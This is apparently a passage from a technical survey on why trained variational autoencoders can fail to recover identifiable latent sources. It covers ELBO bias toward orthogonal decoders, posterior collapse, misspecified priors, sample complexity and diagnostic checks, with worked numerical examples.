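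At β = 4, individual latents of the diagonal model appeared to control background shade, face direction and lighting. The full model's latents mixed such properties more often. The evidence for what each latent controls is visual, as it was for the CelebA faces from the VAE with a Laplace prior. Checking whether the lighting latent matches a true source would require photographs taken under recorded lighting.

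## Why a trained VAE can miss sources that theory says are recoverable

Identifiability theorems apply to models that match the data distribution exactly. A trained VAE maximises the ELBO instead of the likelihood, usually with a guessed prior, a chosen noise level and a finite dataset. Each of these can make it miss sources that the data distribution determines.

### When the ELBO prefers a wrong decoder

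In the low-noise limit, a wrong decoder with orthogonal columns scores better than the true one if its misfit to the data, measured as a KL divergence, is smaller than the true decoder's IMA contrast. This is a deduction from the theorem of Reizinger and colleagues, and they do not state it.

One example is the matrix A = [[1, 0.5], [0, 1]], whose contrast is 0.112 nats, with both sources following a logistic distribution scaled to variance 1. This distribution is a smooth bell curve with slightly heavier tails than a Gaussian. The VAE uses the same distribution as its prior, which satisfies the theorem's conditions. Because the sources are not Gaussian, A is identifiable among linear decoders by Comon's theorem.

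The competitor is W, the linear VAE's orthogonal decoder, which gives the data the same covariance as A. Using W amounts to modeling a rotated version of the sources as independent logistic variables. The rotated sources are not quite independent, but the resulting misfit, computed by numerical integration, is only 0.022 nats.

| Decoder | Misfit to the data | IMA contrast | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
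| True mixing A | 0 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Orthogonal decoder W | 0.022 | 0 | 0.022 |

W wins by 0.09 nats per observation, however large the dataset, and its latents have an MCC of only 0.79. With Laplace sources, which are further from Gaussian, the misfit of W rises to 0.116 nats and A comes out just ahead. (The Laplace density has a kink, so the theorem does not formally cover it.)

A is not the optimum even when it has a higher objective than W. Turning the columns of A slightly towards a right angle reduces the contrast in proportion to the turn but increases the misfit only in proportion to the turn's square, so a small enough turn always raises the objective. With a smooth prior, a low-noise VAE therefore distorts any non-orthogonal linear mixture of two sources at least a little, and it can distort nearly Gaussian sources a lot.

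Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, observed a VAE move away from the true solution in this way. They mixed two Gaussian sources with a piecewise linear function that approximates a rotation whose angle depends on the radius. This mixing is identifiable up to a linear map by the results of Kivva and colleagues. Buchholz and Schölkopf started a ReLU VAE with low noise at the true solution, with the true mixing as its decoder and the inverse as its encoder. Training ended at a simple orthogonal map of the data.

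Buchholz and Schölkopf attribute this to the VAE's preference for simple functions. A more specific reason may be that the data are almost exactly Gaussian, so an orthogonal map, which has zero contrast, fits them nearly as well as the true decoder does. This explanation is informal because the low-noise theorem does not cover ReLU decoders.

A richer posterior removes the penalty. In the example with A, a full covariance matrix would be enough, because the true posterior is close to Gaussian when the noise is low. The gap would then vanish for every linear decoder, and maximising the ELBO would recover A. But with an unrestricted decoder and no labels, removing the penalty also removes the only reason to prefer the true sources, so a richer posterior helps only when something else identifies the model, such as labels or a linear decoder.

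### Latents that the noise switches off

A source can also disappear because its effect on the data is smaller than the decoder's noise. Suppose two sources of variance 1 are mixed by a matrix with orthogonal columns of lengths 2 and 0.5, and the data contain almost no noise. The variances along the principal directions are then 4 and 0.25. A linear VAE should recover both sources, since the columns are orthogonal and differ in length.

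The optimal column for a direction with variance λ has length √(λ − ν), where ν is the decoder's noise variance. If λ is below ν, the optimal length is zero.

| Decoder noise variance ν | Length of first column | Length of second column |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.00 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 1.97 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 1.73 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

At ν = 1, a common default, the second latent has no effect on the output and its posterior equals the prior, which is known as posterior collapse. Adding a short column of length ε in that direction would change the log-likelihood per observation by about ε²(λ − ν)/(2ν²), which is negative, so gradient training does not bring the latent back. In a β-VAE with γ = 1, β takes the place of ν, and raising it from 1 to 4 would remove the first source as well.

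Lucas and colleagues showed that posterior collapse in linear VAEs comes from the likelihood itself, because the model can fit weak variation as noise. Many researchers instead blame the KL term, and a popular remedy is to start training with a small weight on that term and raise it gradually. Lucas and colleagues found that the latents typically still collapse once the weight reaches 1.

In the linear case, learning the noise variance together with the decoder works better because it turns the collapsed solutions from local maxima into saddle points, which training can leave. However, *Failure Modes of Variational Autoencoders and Their Effects on Downstream Tasks* (2020) warns that choosing the noise variance by maximizing the ELBO can give a biased value. This value is the average squared reconstruction error over latents drawn from the encoder, which may differ from the average under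 the true posterior.

Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, connect collapse to a different kind of identifiability, which concerns one fitted model and one dataset, whereas model identifiability compares all parameter values. They call a latent variable non-identifiable at a particular parameter value if p(x|z) is the same for every z, and prove that the exact posterior equals the prior if and only if this holds. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to p(z) · p(x|z), so it equals p(z) exactly when p(x|z) does not depend on z.

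One example is a VAE whose latents come from one of two clusters, trained on data that also have two. In one solution, the fitted clusters match the true ones. In another, both clusters are the same Gaussian and a flexible decoder produces the two groups by itself. Both solutions have the same likelihood, but in the second the cluster label has collapsed. If the data have only one cluster, the label can collapse even when the fitted clusters are correct.

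Wang and colleagues propose decoders that are injective by construction, so different latents always give different distributions over x. Injectivity prevents the exact posterior from collapsing, although a very restrictive encoder family can still collapse on its own. Injectivity does not ensure that the model recovers the sources, because a decoder that scrambles them can also be injective.

### A wrong prior

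A flexible decoder can compensate for a prior of the wrong shape by reshaping each latent, but a restricted decoder cannot always do so. Suppose two uniform sources of variance 1 are observed unmixed (x = s), and we fit a linear decoder with a Laplace prior. Rotating the latents by 45 degrees then raises the log-likelihood by 0.12 nats per observation, because sums and differences of uniform variables are more sharply peaked than the variables themselves. Maximum likelihood therefore favors thoroughly mixed latents over the true sources. Training with the ELBO does not prevent this, since both decoders have orthogonal columns.

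Assuming independence when the sources are correlated is a more serious error. If two unmixed Gaussian sources each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5, the principal directions are their sum and difference. These are independent, as the prior requires, so a linear VAE returns them instead of the true sources, with an MCC of 0.68.

### The wrong number of latents

A linear VAE with too few latents keeps the directions of largest variance and discards the rest. This loss does not show up in the MCC, but it does lower R², the share of each factor's variance that a regression on all the latents explains. Joshi and colleagues found that, for independent factors, average R² falls to about m/d when an encoder keeps only m of d factors. However, mixing does not show up in R², because a regression can undo it.

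A VAE can have fewer latents than factors without losing information. In the circuit example of Joshi and colleagues, temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current determine voltage. The four quantities have only two degrees of freedom, so two latents can carry all the information.

A model with more latents than sources can spread one source over several latents. For instance, it might represent an angle by its sine and cosine, neither of which determines the angle alone. The MCC can then be low even when every factor is fully recoverable. When Joshi and colleagues built such encoders, it was about 0.85 with twice as many latents as factors and 0.65 with ten times as many. The DCI score can instead be too high. For encoders that mixed the factors linearly, it rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of latents grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors.

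### Networks with limited capacity

The low-noise theorem assumes that the encoder finds the best posterior for every observation. A real encoder is a single network of limited size used for all observations, and Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that this can widen the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood. The extra gap depends on how hard the decoder is to invert, so training can favour easily inverted decoders whether or not their Jacobian columns are orthogonal.

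Limited capacity also affects how the model balances errors in the data against errors in the latents. *InfoVAE* (2017) illustrates this with a Gaussian whose mean is off by ε in each of n dimensions, which adds nε²/2 nats to the loss. An error of 0.1 in each dimension adds 0.05 nats over ten latents but 50 nats over 10,000 pixels. If a model cannot fit both well, it will tend to fit the pixels and let the distribution of its latents drift from the prior, so the latents may no longer be independent. Real errors are rarely the same size in every dimension, so the example does not prove that this will always happen.

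### Identifiable models that are almost unidentifiable

Some identifiability theorems cover classes of functions, such as piecewise linear functions or polynomials, that can approximate any continuous injective mixing as closely as desired. Buchholz and Schölkopf point out that such results are brittle because the class contains functions arbitrarily close to every scrambled solution. A wrong model can therefore fit almost perfectly, and telling it from the true one may take an unrealistic amount of data. Their experiment with the radius-dependent rotation is an example. Manring and Huang blamed the same problem for their failure to recover bounded sources.

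A robust result would guarantee nearly correct sources when the assumptions are nearly true. Buchholz and Schölkopf proved one for mixing functions close to a local isometry. They measure the distance from isometry by

Θ = ( ∫ [ dist(J(s), rotations)^p + dist(J(s)⁻¹, rotations)^p ] ds )^(1/p),

where dist is the distance from a matrix to the nearest rotation matrix and p > 1 is a fixed exponent. If Θ is small enough, a suitable procedure recovers sources with

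MCC ≥ 1 − CΘ².

Halving the deviation from isometry thus cuts the upper bound on the loss of MCC to a quarter. The constant C does not depend on the mixing function, but the paper gives no numerical value for it.

The proof has two steps, as for exact isometries. First, a theorem from the mathematics of elastic materials shows that if a map's Jacobian is close to some rotation at every point, the whole map is close to a single rotation plus a shift. This leaves a slightly nonlinear mixture, x = As + ηh(s), where η is small. Second, ordinary linear ICA provably reaches an MCC of at least 1 − C′η² on such mixtures, where C′ is another constant.

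The combined theorem requires independent, non-Gaussian sources on a bounded, connected region, with a density bounded above and away from zero. The sources must also be distinguishable by the measure of non-Gaussianity that the ICA algorithm uses. The theorem does not cover finite samples.

The recovery procedure in Buchholz and Schölkopf considers every model that fits the data, picks the one whose inverse is closest to an isometry, and then applies linear ICA. They say this optimisation is difficult in practice. VAE training instead favours decoders whose Jacobians have orthogonal columns of any length, so it may choose a different model. For example, a polar mixing can have orthogonal columns, and therefore zero contrast, and still be far from an isometry.

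Nelson, Fumero and colleagues tested a simpler version of this recipe in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (2026). They trained ordinary autoencoders, used weight decay to limit how much the decoder stretches distances, and applied linear ICA to the latents. The method averaged 0.65 over four image datasets on a modularity score, which measures whether each latent encodes only one factor, compared with 0.39 without ICA and 0.59 for a β-VAE. On the one dataset of real photographs, which shows a robot arm, it scored 0.44, slightly below the β-VAE's 0.45 and well below the β-TC-VAE's 0.51. They used the true factors to select the models, so these scores are best cases.

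*Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) finds a threshold for a weaker kind of recovery, in which only groups of latents have to be correct. The groups are still recovered exactly if the violation of the assumed structure is below the threshold. Above it, the error is nonzero but bounded.

### How much data is enough

Even a correct objective needs enough data. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* proposes that the number of samples required to reach an MCC of 1 − ε with probability 1 − δ grows in proportion to

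(d + log(1/δ)) / (ε²Δ),

where d is the number of sources. Δ is the smallest KL divergence between the source distributions under any two values of a label u. Halving the error would take four times as many samples.

The result concerns contrastive learning with labels, not the ELBO. It assumes a smooth mixing function with a smooth inverse, an encoder class of limited complexity, and training that finds the exact minimum of the loss. An extension to gradient descent assumes the loss has no poor stationary points.

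These assumptions do not seem to be enough. If u changes only one of ten sources, Δ can be as large as we like, yet the contrastive loss contains no information about the other nine. A condition on Δ alone therefore cannot replace the requirement that u change the sources in enough different ways. The argument that no method could need fewer samples is also flawed, because the problems it uses all share one mixing function, and a single encoder, the inverse of that function, solves them all.

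The paper's experiments are inconsistent too. Based on one, about 500d/Δ samples should give an error of 0.1, which means 5,000 samples for ten sources when Δ = 1. In another experiment with those values, the error was between 0.53 and 0.65 and tended to grow with longer training. Across several training set-ups, the error hardly fell as the sample grew from 500 to 10,000. When training started near the true solution, the error fell from 0.58 to 0.51, but at the predicted rate it would have fallen to about 0.13.

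The formula therefore does not reliably predict how many samples are needed, even for contrastive learning. Manring and Huang list the sample complexity of VAEs trained without labels as an open problem.

### Checks on a trained model

When the true sources are unknown, researchers most often check for recovery by training several models from different random seeds and comparing their latents. Nelson and colleagues call agreement between runs *statistical identifiability* and agreement with the true sources *structural identifiability*. Statistical identifiability does not imply structural identifiability, since linear VAEs trained from different seeds can learn the same wrong axes.

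Disagreement is more informative, because if two runs differ by more than the harmless changes, at least one of them is wrong. If the runs agree after fitting the best rotation between their latents, they have learnt the same space and differ only in their axes. Nelson and colleagues proved that two models with the same outputs should approximately agree up to a rotation, reflection and shift if their decoders hardly distort distances. If a decoder changes small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, the mismatch is at most a constant times √(2L + L²). This bound rises from 0.14 times the constant at L = 0.01 to 0.46 times at L = 0.1.

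Other checks test particular causes of failure.

| Check | What a bad result indicates | What a good result cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the KL term of each latent | A value near zero means that the latent has collapsed | Active latents that mix several sources |
| Vary the noise variance and the number of latents | The solution depends on these settings | A wrong solution that is stable |
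| Measure the decoder's IMA contrast | The diagonal posterior fits poorly | An orthogonal decoder with the wrong axes, such as W |
| Retrain with a full posterior covariance | If the latents change, the diagonal posterior helped to choose them | A prior or decoder that favours the same wrong axes in both models |
| Generate data from the trained decoder and fit a new VAE to them | Training cannot recover even the model's own latents | A true mixing unlike the learnt one |

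In the example with A, the linear VAE's solution would pass the last check even though it does not recover the original sources. Its decoder W has orthogonal columns of different lengths, so a new VAE trained on data from W would recover the latents used to generate that data.

Testing recovery directly requires measurements of the true sources. Even a small labelled subset is enough to compute the MCC and R², provided that the samples greatly outnumber the latents. Joshi and colleagues advise also reporting the score of random latents, to show how much of the result is due to chance. A high score on such a subset does not show whether the model recovers sources that nobody measured, or whether recovery holds under conditions that the subset does not contain.
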